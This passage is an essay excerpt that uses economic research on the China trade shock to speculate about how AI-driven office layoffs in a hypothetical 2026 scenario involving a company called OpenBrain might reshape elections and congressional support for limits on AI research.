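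Places with more competition from Chinese imports moved towards Republicans in presidential elections. In congressional elections, they became less likely to elect moderates. Mostly white areas became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and majority-minority areas became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. In a separate note, the same economists estimated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and with them the presidency. Trump won the three states by about 78,000 votes in total.

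Job losses can therefore decide a national election even if they change only a few votes in most places. But policy was very slow to respond. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and the United States didn't impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson, 2024) found no gain in employment in the industries that the tariffs protected, but support for Trump and Republicans rose in the places where those industries were concentrated. Voters rewarded a politician for taking their side, and didn't seem to mind much that the tariffs hadn't helped them.

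If office layoffs had the same effects in 2026, they would change who governs long before they changed what OpenBrain does. A symbolic law might satisfy many of the people who were laid off. The layoffs would also divide Congress at a time when limits on research would need votes from both parties.

Office workers might get a faster political response than factory workers did when Chinese competition took their jobs. Office workers vote more, have more money, and live in large numbers near the politicians and journalists who decide what counts as a crisis. AI job losses would also happen over months in this version of the story, whereas Chinese competition built up over years. But factory workers could blame a foreign country, and a president could tax its goods without slowing an American industry he believed the country needed. A politician who blames OpenBrain for layoffs has to explain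 why slowing the company wouldn't help China.
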